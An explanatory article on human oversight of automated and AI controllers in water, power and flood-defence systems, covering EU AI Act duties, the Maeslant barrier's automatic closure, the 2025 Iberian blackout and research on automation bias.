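The alarm sounds earlier on the hot day, but the people work no faster, and the weak water reaches the houses 20 minutes before they shut the valve. In the last column, an added alarm sounds as soon as the pump rate leaves its usual range, so nobody has to wait for the water to reach the outlet sensor. They then shut the valve four minutes before the weak water would reach the houses, a margin that one phone call could use up.

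Typical times can also mislead. If one diagnosis in ten takes 35 minutes instead of 20, then one time in ten the total on an ordinary day rises to 95 minutes and the operator is late. The "last time to decide" that Mussi and colleagues define covers only the end of this sequence. On the ordinary day it is 15:20, because the valve takes ten minutes to close, but knowing that deadline doesn't help an operator whose alarm sounds at 15:25.

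If no arrangement of alarms and staff satisfies the inequality, a person cannot be the check on that fault. The valve would have to close automatically after the outlet alarm. On the hot day, it would be shut after 35 minutes, and the operator would decide when to reopen it. Power grid failures are often too fast for a person to stop. The final collapse of the Iberian grid in April 2025, for example, took less than a minute.

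### Faults too slow for one shift

Other faults, such as drift that lowers the average dose by 1 percent a month, develop too slowly for an operator to notice on any single night. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, an operator corrects or stops individual actions. Systemic oversight uses data from days or weeks and can lead to retraining the model or changing procedures. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. At the chlorine plant, a process engineer might compare three months of doses with laboratory results, and a compliance officer might make the supplier retrain the controller.

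The framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and has 20 authors from fields including psychology, computer science and law. It turns the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues into questions a company can ask about its own oversight. Is the sign of trouble available in time, and will the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly? Does the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and is the action feasible at that moment?

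Gaube and colleagues put these questions into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. Finding such a risk before an accident is useful, but the template has not been tested in an experiment that measures harm prevented, and none of the four cases is a power or water system. Gaube and colleagues also note that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and that these systems may need guardrails before they enter service.

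### Doing the job again instead of overseeing it

People can carry out an oversight job differently from how its designers intended. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three people, all experienced at grading student work in computer science or psychology. Participants received 82 student answers, the points an AI system had given each answer, and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes to check the grading, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Each group then discussed the experience and, in a second session, designed a better interface on paper.

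Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. All four groups concluded that this was inefficient and that they could not finish. One participant knew that the task was to oversee the AI but "reverted to old habits" because the page looked like an exam. On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some answers: those with zero or full points, unusual ones, or those of students who might fail because of a mistake.

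Faas and colleagues drew four requirements from the discussions. Participants wanted to understand their role, understand the AI's abilities and how it reached its decisions, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people and with the AI. The researchers combined these with research on job design to produce twelve points for designers to consider. Some involve trade-offs. For example, giving the AI a human-like character could make the work more pleasant but might also increase bias. In their paper designs, two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers to avoid encouraging people to grade everything again. Another idea was to start with the answers the AI was least confident about.

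The study has only 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, and does not report how many grading errors they caught, so it cannot show that the new designs would help people catch more. Grading exams also lacks the time pressure of managing water that is already in a main. Still, operators could plausibly react as the participants first did. Someone who has set chlorine doses by hand for 15 years, and now has to approve a program's doses, may well recalculate each one until the workload makes that impossible. Without a better plan for what to check, they could then start approving everything.

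One participant mainly checked answers that had received full points, where any correction would lower a student's mark, and felt bad about it. Another tried to prevent unfair fails and found the work more satisfying. Control room operators might react similarly if an override causes visible trouble, such as a pump shutdown, while the accident it prevents is never seen.

### What European law asks

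The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As Sterz and colleagues set out, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

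- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 also requires the deployer to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. At a waterworks, halting in a safe state means switching to a fallback, because the water goes untreated if a chlorine pump just stops.

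Most of the list corresponds to the conditions of knowledge, power and self-control. Sterz and colleagues find little in it about intentions, and criticise it as a loose collection that includes both a concrete stop button and a vague duty to enable understanding. The list refers to the system's output but not its input, which a fouled sensor would corrupt. None of the five items mentions time. A rule at the end of *Article 14* requires two qualified people to verify a result, but it concerns systems that identify people, so it does not require a second operator in a control room.

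Whether Article 14 covers a controller depends on the term "safety component". The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, because a failure could endanger many lives. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes such components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. The European Commission gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

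The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. According to an introductory passage, AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation has no safety function. A program that detects low chlorine and shuts a valve should therefore qualify, and one that predicts the plant's electricity bill should not. A learned controller sold to save chemicals is harder to classify, because its stated purpose is efficiency but its failure could make a town ill. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reads the Commission's draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway", with several conditions that a system must meet together. Some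 controllers that could do serious harm may therefore fall outside Article 14.

The amendment also postponed the duties for AI in water and energy supply from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later units of the same model. A controller model first sold in November 2027 could therefore be installed unchanged in a private plant in 2029 without having to comply with Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems were previously exempt.

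Someone has to decide what counts as compliance with a human oversight requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive measurements of how well oversight works. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but the plant has to introduce a fault in a simulator and watch the operators to find out whether they would press the button in time.

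### Guidance for plant operators

The guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 is advisory, but it deals directly with physical plants and applies whether or not a controller is legally a safety component. It states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of a plant. Much of the rest covers what they need to exercise that responsibility.

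To help operators recognize when an AI system is wrong, CISA recommends training them to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. At the chlorine plant, the hand sample provides this check. CISA also advises companies to keep false alarms rare, because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. To give operators the power to intervene, it suggests contracts that let the plant switch off AI features in equipment it buys, and a fallback for every process that uses AI. The plant should also set thresholds in advance for switching to the fallback, so that operators don't have to argue in the moment that the controller has become unreliable.

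CISA advises against giving AI much active control without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, CISA recommends triggers that bring a person in, such as a safety threshold or a disagreement with another sensor. Such triggers are more realistic than requiring approval for every action, but they are useful only if they leave enough time to respond, as the hot day at the chlorine plant shows. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants, because they can invent plausible but false information.

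### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems, an argument that Sterz and colleagues summarise. There is little evidence that people can reliably combine their own judgment with a machine's to reach better decisions than either would alone. People accept wrong outputs, as experiments on automation bias have found, and they also override correct ones. Training and confidence scores help in some studies but not in others. Organisations often introduce AI to outperform human experts, yet then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a system before a rule relies on them to do so.

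A made-up example shows how requiring human oversight could increase harm. Suppose the chlorine plant's old controller makes two dangerous errors a year, and a new one is cheaper but makes ten. The company would normally reject the new controller, but the law requires an operator to oversee it, and the company buys it on the assumption that the operator will catch nine of the ten errors. If the operator catches only four, six get through, three times as many as before. The operator may also be blamed for those six. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

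The best reply, which Sterz and colleagues make in part, is that this argument applies only to oversight that lacks the conditions it needs. The evidence is mixed, and in some studies people did catch automated errors. Some ways of dividing the work between people and programs also improve results. In one, a program produces a set of answers with a guaranteed probability of containing the right one. The program acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. This made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

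The example also depends on the gap between the nine errors the company expects the operator to catch and the four the operator actually catches. A plant can measure that gap, and doing so is easier in a control room than in many of the government offices Green had in mind, because a simulator can produce a fault with a known right answer. A precise estimate takes many trials, because if operators catch nine of ten planted faults, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 percent to more than 99 percent. Operators are also probably more alert in a drill than on an ordinary night.

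Green and his critics both want evidence about what the overseer can do, but they differ over what to do in the meantime. Sterz and colleagues would keep human oversight as a safeguard while researchers work out when it is effective. Green's caution seems the safer guide for a plant that has not yet measured its operators' performance, which means the plant should choose its controller and set the operating limits as if nobody would catch the controller's errors.

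## Who should have the last word, the operator or the machine

An operator who is alert, well informed and has time to act may still disagree with the controller, so the owner of a plant has to settle beforehand whose decision counts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid of the United States, Canada and a small part of Mexico, took the position in a November 2024 white paper that the operator should have the final input on AI-generated actions. The Dutch government took the opposite approach when it built the Maeslant storm surge barrier near Rotterdam in the 1990s. It gave the decision to close the barrier to a computer, on the assumption that a person gets about one decision in 1,000 wrong.

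The barrier's computer follows rules that engineers wrote, so its record is only weak evidence about learned controllers. But it is an unusually well-documented case of a government taking a life-and-death decision away from operators. Dutch engineers have spent more than 20 years estimating how often the arrangement would fail.

"Final input" in NERC's principle could mean that the operator must approve the machine's actions (in the loop) or only that the operator can override them (on the loop). The Maeslant barrier, where staff can take over by hand, already comes close to satisfying the second reading. The choice between the two can double the chance of failure, as a worked example below shows.

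### How the barrier closes

The Maeslant barrier has two hollow gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, that rest in docks on either side of the New Waterway, the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. About two million people live behind it. But closing it shuts off one of the world's busiest ports, which costs millions of euros according to CGI, the company that built the decision system. The barrier therefore can't close every time the wind rises.

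The system, called BOS after its Dutch initials, works roughly as follows:

1. BOS collects readings from weather stations and buoys. Every ten minutes it calculates the water levels to expect at Rotterdam and at Dordrecht, a city further inland.
2. It compares the forecast with two thresholds, 3.0 metres at Rotterdam and 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, both measured from a Dutch reference level close to mean sea level. If the forecast exceeds either one, the barrier has to close.
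3. It chooses the moment. When the Rhine carries less than 6,000 cubic metres a second, the barrier closes once the sea has risen to 2 metres. When the river is higher, it closes earlier, at the turn of the tide, to leave room behind the gates for river water.
4. BOS sends commands to a second control system, which runs the machinery. The docks fill with water, their doors open and motors push the floating gates into the channel.
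5. The gates take in water and sink to the bottom, which takes up to two hours.
6. After the surge, pumps empty the gates, which float up and return to their docks. In some storms they have to float up early to let river water out, then sink again.

None of these steps requires human action. *Maeslant Barrier*, by the Dutch public works and water agency Rijkswaterstaat, describes the closure as fully automatic, but adds that when the agency expects flooding, a team is always on hand to monitor it and intervene manually if necessary. This is level 7 or above on the Sheridan and Verplank scale. People still control the policy, because they chose the thresholds. These are lower than the level at which the dikes inland would probably fail. The margin allows for errors in the forecast and for river water that collects behind the gates.

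The barrier closed automatically on 21 December 2023, during storm Pia. The gates shut just after 22:00, according to the Netherlands Water Partnership. The government's storm report, Rijkswaterstaat's *Stormvloedrapport 101 van 21 en 22 december 2023 storm Pia*, records it as the first automatic closure at the normal closing level since the barrier was completed in 1997. The word "normal" matters because Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues (2008), in *Software Engineering with Formal Methods*, report an autonomous operation in November 2007. Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, class every closure before 2023 as a test or an operator intervention.

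By either count, the barrier had very little experience of real storms after 26 years. One success is compatible with almost any failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that the barrier fails less than once in 100 times, engineers would need about 300 consecutive successful closures. Tests add some evidence, but they don't reproduce a severe storm. The published failure probabilities therefore come from fault trees, diagrams that break a failure down into combinations of smaller ones, such as a stuck valve or a software error. Engineers estimate the probability of each smaller failure and use those estimates to calculate the total.

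### Does a person fail once in 1,000 decisions?

The designers started from the flood risk. According to CGI, the barrier had to limit flooding to once in 10,000 years, so it could wrongly stay open no more than once in 100,000 decisions. If people fail once in 1,000 decisions, they are 100 times too unreliable for the job. *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), a doctoral thesis funded by Rijkswaterstaat, finds the same motive in the contractor's 1989 design documents, which specified fully automatic closure to avoid human error.

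CGI calls the figure of one in 1,000 scientifically proven but gives no source. Human error rates vary with training and task, and one in 1,000 is about the best a person can do on an easy task. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, a master's thesis at Delft (Waasdorp, 2025), uses error rates from a handbook that the nuclear industry uses. They range from 0.001, for a highly trained operator who has to detect something simple, to 0.6, for an untrained one who has to make a complex diagnosis.

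Deciding to close is easy when the forecast for Rotterdam is 3.6 metres, but harder when one forecast gives 2.9 metres and the next gives 3.1, ships are waiting in the channel, and the operator knows what an unnecessary closure costs. The designers may therefore have overestimated human operators, which would strengthen their case against requiring approval. But the handbook's figures also give reason to doubt that operators could rescue the system, because working out why a dock door won't open, at night in a storm, is much closer to the complex diagnosis than to the simple detection.

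After the decision was automated, people were still responsible for making sure that everything worked beforehand. Waasdorp reports that staff once serviced a water pump without testing it afterwards, and only found out that it didn't work when they needed it. Automatic closure can't prevent such an error, and may give staff fewer chances to notice it.

### Was the machine reliable enough?

The designers also argued that a computer could meet the target that a person could not. For BOS, the evidence comes mainly from its builder, CGI, which reports that the system is more than 99.995 percent reliable per operation, or fewer than one failure in 20,000 operations. CGI also says that proving the required reliability by testing would take at least 2,000 years. The developers relied instead on two fault-tolerant computers, code inspections, and formal methods, which use mathematics to specify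 exactly what a program must do.

Reliability estimates for the barrier as a whole have been much worse. The table gives the probabilities that it fails to close when it should.

| Requirement or estimate | Probability | Human rescue included? |
|---|---|---|
| Original design requirement | 1 in 1,000 | No, the design relied on automation |
| Reassessment published in 2003 | About 1 in 10 | No formal procedures yet |
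| Fault tree of 2005 | 4 in 100 | No |
| Present legal limit | 1 in 100 | Yes |
| Fault tree examined by Waasdorp | 7 in 100 | No |

Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the hundredfold gap between the design requirement and the 2003 estimate. The designers had made one estimate for all the software, while the new analysis estimated each software task separately, and the lowest possible figure for a single task exceeded the designers' total. The designers had also assumed a first-rate safety organisation, which Rijkswaterstaat had not set up. The gap matters a great deal for Rotterdam because, according to Mooyaart, failure to close accounts for more than 70 percent of the city's flood frequency, while the strength and height of the gates matter much less.

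None of this shows that a person should have kept the decision. In the 2005 fault tree, hardware faults, software faults and common-cause failures all contributed heavily, and a jammed door stops a closure whoever orders it. Human error contributed less than 5 percent, as one might expect of a barrier designed to need so few human actions. The designers may well have been right about who should give the order.

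They were less right about doing without people altogether. Rijkswaterstaat concluded that the barrier could not reach one failure in 1,000 closures, and relaxed the requirement to one in 100 after a study found that this would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dike. To meet even the relaxed requirement, it introduced stricter maintenance and gave staff formal procedures for repairing or working around failures during a closure. Mooyaart later asked five experts to look for improvements in the 2005 analysis as if starting afresh, and they ranked human rescue after a software failure first.

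The fault tree that Waasdorp examined gives the barrier a failure probability of 0.07 before anyone intervenes. The legal limit is 0.01, so staff would have to correct six out of every seven failed closures to meet it. Mooyaart reports that the barrier's managers still have difficulty meeting the limit.

### What the estimates leave out

A fault tree includes only the failures someone has put into it. Reliability experts at Rijkswaterstaat have complained that the barrier's analysis misses important ones. Waasdorp listed many candidates and examined three: events that nobody had modelled, the ageing of components, and the assumed success rates for human rescue.

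The third is the most relevant to the operator's role. The official analysis takes its human error rates from the same nuclear handbook, and nobody has checked them against the performance of the barrier's own staff. Waasdorp simulated three levels of training, scaled so that normal training gave the barrier a failure probability of 0.01, the legal limit. That probability fell to 0.004 with well-trained staff and rose to 0.09 with badly trained staff. The exact values depend on the scaling, but a twentyfold difference suggests that Rijkswaterstaat could learn more from timing its staff in realistic drills than from refining the fault tree again.

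Waasdorp asked nine experts about the events that nobody had modelled, and four gave estimates. On average, they thought each missing event would raise the existing failure probability by about 5 percent, from 0.01 to 0.0105, but their estimates varied widely. One thought that severe storm conditions might double the probability, since the barrier has never faced a storm as bad as the one it was designed for. The experts also disagreed about whether human judgement is a risk or a safeguard. Another expert gave negative figures for human decision-making, reasoning that people's decisions make a successful closure more likely.

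Combining all the missing events, Waasdorp arrives at a failure probability between 0.31 and 0.34, and warns that readers should not take it literally. There is a stronger reason to disregard it. The method treats each missing event as a separate way to fail, with this probability:

0.01 × (1 + the increase the experts expected)

The original 0.01 is therefore counted again for every event, and the published results imply about 36 events. Even if the experts had said that none of the events made any difference, the method would have given 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 0.30. Counting the 0.01 once and adding 5 percent of it for each of the 36 events gives roughly 0.028. That is still almost three times the legal limit, but it rests on the judgement of four people and is too high if the events overlap, as several seem to.

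The estimate for the machinery also has weaknesses. The largest source of failure in it is the software that controls the dock doors, which the analysis rates by a method that researchers have since criticised as unreliable. Rating the software one reliability class higher lowers the total by a fifth. With uncertainties this large in both estimates, the Dutch figures can't show exactly how much the operators add, but they do show which arrangement to worry about.

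### Approval, backup and veto in numbers

Suppose a barrier's automatic system fails to close the barrier in one of every 100 storms that require it. In one arrangement, an operator must approve each closure and wrongly withholds approval once in 1,000 times, which is the designers' figure. In the other, the machine closes the barrier without approval, and the operator steps in only when it fails.

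| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of failing to close |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| Operator must approve | 1 − 0.99 × 0.999 | 1.1% |
| Operator rescues half of the failures | 0.01 × 0.5 | 0.5% |
| As above, but 40% of failures also mislead the operator | 0.01 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) | 0.7% |
| As above, and the operator wrongly stops 1 good closure in 1,000 | 0.007 + 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.8% |
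| As above, but the operator wrongly stops 1 good closure in 200 | 0.007 + 0.99 × 0.005 | 1.2% |

Requiring a person's approval makes the closure slightly less reliable, because the machine must order it and the person must agree. Using the person as a backup makes it more reliable, since the closure then fails only if the machine fails and the person doesn't step in.

The fourth row allows for common-cause failures, which mislead the operator as well as the machine. If the forecast for Rotterdam is 2.6 metres and the water is going to reach 3.4, BOS will not close the barrier, and an operator who reads the same forecast has no reason to object. An independent forecast or a tide gauge further out to sea would lower the 40 percent share of such failures, and might cost less than training operators to rescue more of the other failures. If 40 percent of the real barrier's failures also misled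 the staff, about 3 failures in 100 would remain even if operators rescued all the others.

The last two rows add wrong vetoes. An operator who can override a failing machine can usually also stop one that is working properly, perhaps because the forecast has just dipped or the harbour master has phoned. With these figures, an operator makes the barrier safer if they wrongly veto fewer than about one in 330 good closures, and less safe if they veto more. One answer is to make a closure easier to start than to stop. Staff could start one with a single command but need a second person's agreement, or a reason from a written list, to stop it.

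An operator who must approve closures and can also rescue failed ones gives the same 0.8 percent as in the fifth row, if they make the same number of mistakes. But mistakes are easier to make when approval is compulsory, because an operator who has fallen asleep, lost the connection or been called away blocks the closure by doing nothing. If the operator has a veto instead, the barrier still closes.

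The example so far ignores unnecessary closures, which approval is good at preventing. Suppose a missed closure costs €5 billion on average and an unnecessary one €5 million. Requiring approval raises the chance of a missed closure by a tenth of a percentage point, which adds an expected cost of about €5 million per dangerous storm. To offset that, approval would have to prevent at least one unnecessary closure per dangerous storm. If operators wrongly vetoed closure in one of every 200 dangerous storms, the expected cost would be about €25 million per dangerous storm. Requiring approval is therefore probably not worthwhile for the barrier.

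On a power grid, the same calculation can favor human approval, which is the best argument for NERC's position. A hypothetical program makes 10,000 proposals to reroute power around busy lines, and 100 of them are wrong. If operators must approve each one, catch half of the wrong ones and refuse one good proposal in 1,000, they prevent 50 harmful actions and lose about 10 useful ones. Losing a useful action may only mean paying a power station to produce less for an hour, while a harmful one could cut off power to a town. The grid is also usually safe while it waits for a person's decision, whereas an open storm barrier becomes more dangerous every hour.

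NERC and the Dutch designers can therefore both be right about their own systems. Who should have the last word depends on whether it is worse to act wrongly or to fail to act, and on how long the system stays safe if nobody does anything.

### When there is no time to ask

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity after excessive voltage spread through the grid. Long power lines that carry little current tend to push the voltage up, and grid companies pull it down with shunt reactors, which are large coils connected to the grid. Spanish operators switched these reactors by hand, and about 42 percent of the reactor capacity was not connected when it was needed.

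Generators disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to prevent damage. When they did so that day, the grid lost some of its ability to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Spain and Portugal separated from the grids of France and Morocco only 24 seconds after the first major disconnection.

That is too little time for effective oversight, so an operator could not have served as a check on this part of the failure, even with a required approval or a veto.

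By contrast, requiring human action seems hard to defend for tasks like connecting the reactors. There was time to connect more of them before the generators began to trip, but a person had to decide that the voltage was high enough and then send the command. A relay can connect a reactor automatically when the voltage passes a set level, and a mistaken connection is easy to undo. The 42 percent figure is not enough to conclude that automatic switching would have prevented the blackout, however, because that would depend on where the unused reactors were and how early they came on.

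The blackout also counts against leaving everything to machines. Load shedding, the grid's last automatic defence, reacted fast enough and carried out its instructions correctly, but it failed because it was not designed for excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers helps to balance supply and demand, but it also leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

An operator could not have corrected this in the seconds that remained either. Human judgement would have had to come earlier, when engineers decided which emergencies the automatic defences should cover, or on the day, when operators chose how much reactor capacity to keep in use. It became useful again while the grid was being restored, which took hours and required coordination with neighbouring grid operators. A hasty step could have caused a second collapse.

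### Matching the machine's freedom to the consequences

If neither the operator nor the machine should always have the last word, a control room needs a rule for dividing decisions between them. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose one that they call bounded autonomy. The two researchers, at the Arctic University of Norway, distinguish four arrangements, and want an organisation to choose among them for each function separately:

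- **Full automation**, within fixed safety limits and with a fallback, for routine operation and for actions that people are physically too slow to take, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds.
- **Human on the loop**, for steady operation and for predicting when equipment needs maintenance.
- **Human in the loop**, for decisions with serious consequences, such as restoring service after a failure.
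- **Human in command**, for crises. People set the goals, the limits and the points at which the machine must hand a problem upwards, and the machine works only inside those bounds.

The argument is that people and AI tend to fail in different circumstances. AI copes with variation that resembles its training data, but it may become unpredictable when failures cascade in a way that nobody has recorded. People are better at recognising that a situation is new and at weighing one harm against another, but the stress of a crisis narrows their attention and makes them less tolerant of complexity. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore want organisations to invest in simulator training and exercises alongside the technology. They argue from earlier research and did not test their proposal in an experiment. Most of their examples are robots that inspect pipes, cables and pylons, not controllers that run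 a grid or a waterworks.

The proposal handles the Spanish case well. Voltage control in the last seconds should be fully automated, operators should be in the loop in restoring supply, and people in command should design the defence plan. The proposal also partly fits the Maeslant barrier, where the government sets the thresholds in advance, the computer applies them, and the staff can take over.

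It is harder to apply to the decision to close. The consequences are grave, because closing protects two million people from the sea, so under the third rule a person should have to approve it. But in the worked example, requiring approval raised the chance of a flood. The exception for speed doesn't apply, because the forecast gives hours of warning, not milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen list many factors to consider, including risk, complexity, response time and the operator's mental workload, but don't say which should take priority when they conflict.

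The scheme would work better if it split "consequence" into the harm from a wrong action and the harm from no action. Requiring the operator's approval suits decisions where only a wrong action would do great harm. If only inaction would, the machine should act and the operator should be able to step in if it goes wrong. Decisions where both would do great harm are difficult, and the system then needs either a way to give the operator more time or a smaller action that the machine can start without approval and people can still reverse.

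The chlorine plant has decisions of each kind. The controller can raise the dose a little on its own when the reading falls, within its operating limits, because an unnecessary increase does no harm. Switching the town to a different river intake can wait an hour and might bring in polluted water, so an operator should approve it. Shutting the main to the town by mistake would cut off water that hospitals and fire hydrants need, but shutting it too late is also dangerous. The plant could let the controller divert suspect water to a holding tank at once, which gives the operator perhaps half an hour to take a sample before deciding whether to shut the main. How well that works depends on the size of the tank and on whether the operator checks the sample or just accepts the controller's reading.

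## Automation bias: accepting what the system says

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. An operator who accepts a controller's reading without taking a sample may be saving time sensibly or may be overlooking a fault. Automation bias can lead to an omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, the chlorine level in a water supply falls, no alarm sounds, and nobody looks at the trend on the screen. Automation bias can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction despite available evidence against it. For example, an operator cuts the chlorine dose on a program's advice even though a laboratory result shows that the level is already low. Complacency is the closely related habit of checking an automated system less often than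 its actual reliability warrants.

### When relying on the machine is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, so unchecked acceptance is not a fault in itself. In simplified form, a check is worthwhile if:

chance that the output is wrong × harm the check would prevent > cost of the check

Suppose a hand sample at the chlorine plant costs €50 in staff time and a wrong dose costs €20,000. If the program gets one dose in 100 wrong, skipping the sample costs €200 on average, so the operator should take the sample every time. If the program gets one in 1,000 wrong, skipping costs €20 on average, so it is reasonable to accept the dose without a sample, even if it turns out to be wrong. The plant still needs occasional samples, because staff can't estimate the program's error rate without them.

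Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, add that a mistake counts as bias only if the person had access to contradictory evidence that someone with the right expertise could have recognised with reasonable effort. An operator whose only sensor is fouled is mistaken but not biased. Jovchevski et al. call the bias weak when a person never consults the evidence and strong when a person has seen it and follows the machine anyway. A more prominent display might help an operator who never looked at the laboratory result, but it would do little for one who read the result and trusted the program instead.

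A sceptic could answer that following the program against one's own judgement is often rational. If the operator answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time and the program 95 percent, with independent errors, they will disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the program will be right in 19 of those. An operator who always defers to the program will abandon a correct answer in the other four, and each of those will look like strong automation bias.

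Jovchevski and colleagues reply that people's reliance on a system should match what it can do in the case at hand, however unsure they feel. For example, a loan officer who knows that a scoring program was trained on few applicants with irregular incomes has good reason to discount its score for such an applicant, however accurate it is on average. The reply is convincing for cases with a known weakness. In other cases, establishing bias requires comparing many decisions rather than pointing to a single wrong one.

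### Skitka's flight experiment

In *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka made such a comparison with 80 undergraduates. Each student completed eight trials of a simplified flight task, and each trial lasted a little over eight minutes. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events in all.

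Half the students had an automated aid, which announced events on the screen and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students could therefore check the aid against the gauges and map on the same screen at any time.

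| Events | Number | Average score with the aid | Average score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Not announced by the aid | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Wrong instruction from the aid | 6 | 2.08 | About 6 | −3.92 |
| All | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Yet the aid improved the total score by about five points because it helped a lot with the ordinary events.

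On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so their errors did not come from overestimating it. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, but they answered that question after the trials, so some may have agreed as a way of explaining their mistakes to themselves.

A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88 out of 100, and the students in the study actually scored 88.67. They corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve errors but made about five errors on the 88 events it got right, so their checking added less than one point.

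### When the aid does more harm than good

Whether an aid like Skitka's is worth having depends on what the different errors cost. It gained 11.18 correct responses on ordinary events and lost 2.26 + 3.92 = 6.18 on the twelve where it was wrong. If an error on one of those twelve costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the aid does net harm when:

6.18 × k > 11.18, so when k is greater than about 1.8

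That is a low standard. At the chlorine plant, an error in ordinary conditions might waste some chemicals, but an error during an unusual storm could make people ill. A learned controller is also most likely to be wrong in unusual conditions, so its errors will tend to happen when they do the most harm.

The figure is approximate, partly because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button, but counted only correct responses to ordinary events. The experiment's aid was also wrong far more often than would be acceptable in most plants. If it had been wrong on one event in 1,000, and people had behaved in the same way, the break-even value of k would rise from 1.8 to almost 250. But people would probably behave differently with a more reliable aid, which would reduce the gain. If they stopped checking altogether and got every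 one of the aid's failures wrong, the break-even value would be only about 130.

### Why people stop checking

In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. Their account has three main parts:

- **Competing tasks.** People check an automated process less when they also have manual work to do. Skitka's students had to keep the joystick moving all the time, while a missed gauge event passed without any visible consequence.
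- **Expectation.** After the aid has been right 50 times in a row, looking at the gauge seems to add nothing, so the eyes go elsewhere.
- **Looking without registering.** Some people do look at the contradictory reading and still follow the aid. They see the number but don't process it, much as a driver can look straight at a cyclist and pull out.

The last of these makes it harder to distinguish weak bias from strong bias. An eye-tracker can show that an operator looked at the laboratory result, but not whether the operator considered and discounted it or never took it in. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence to separate the two.

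A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even in people doing a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace, so competing tasks can't be the whole explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A plant that requires a written report for every override adds the same kind of extra work.

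Accurate automation can increase automation bias because operators come to expect it to be right. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment*, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that people also came to rely too much on an AI's recommendations over repeated sessions, even when the sessions were short and spread out. Fatigue is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, and more frequent breaks would not fully solve the problem.

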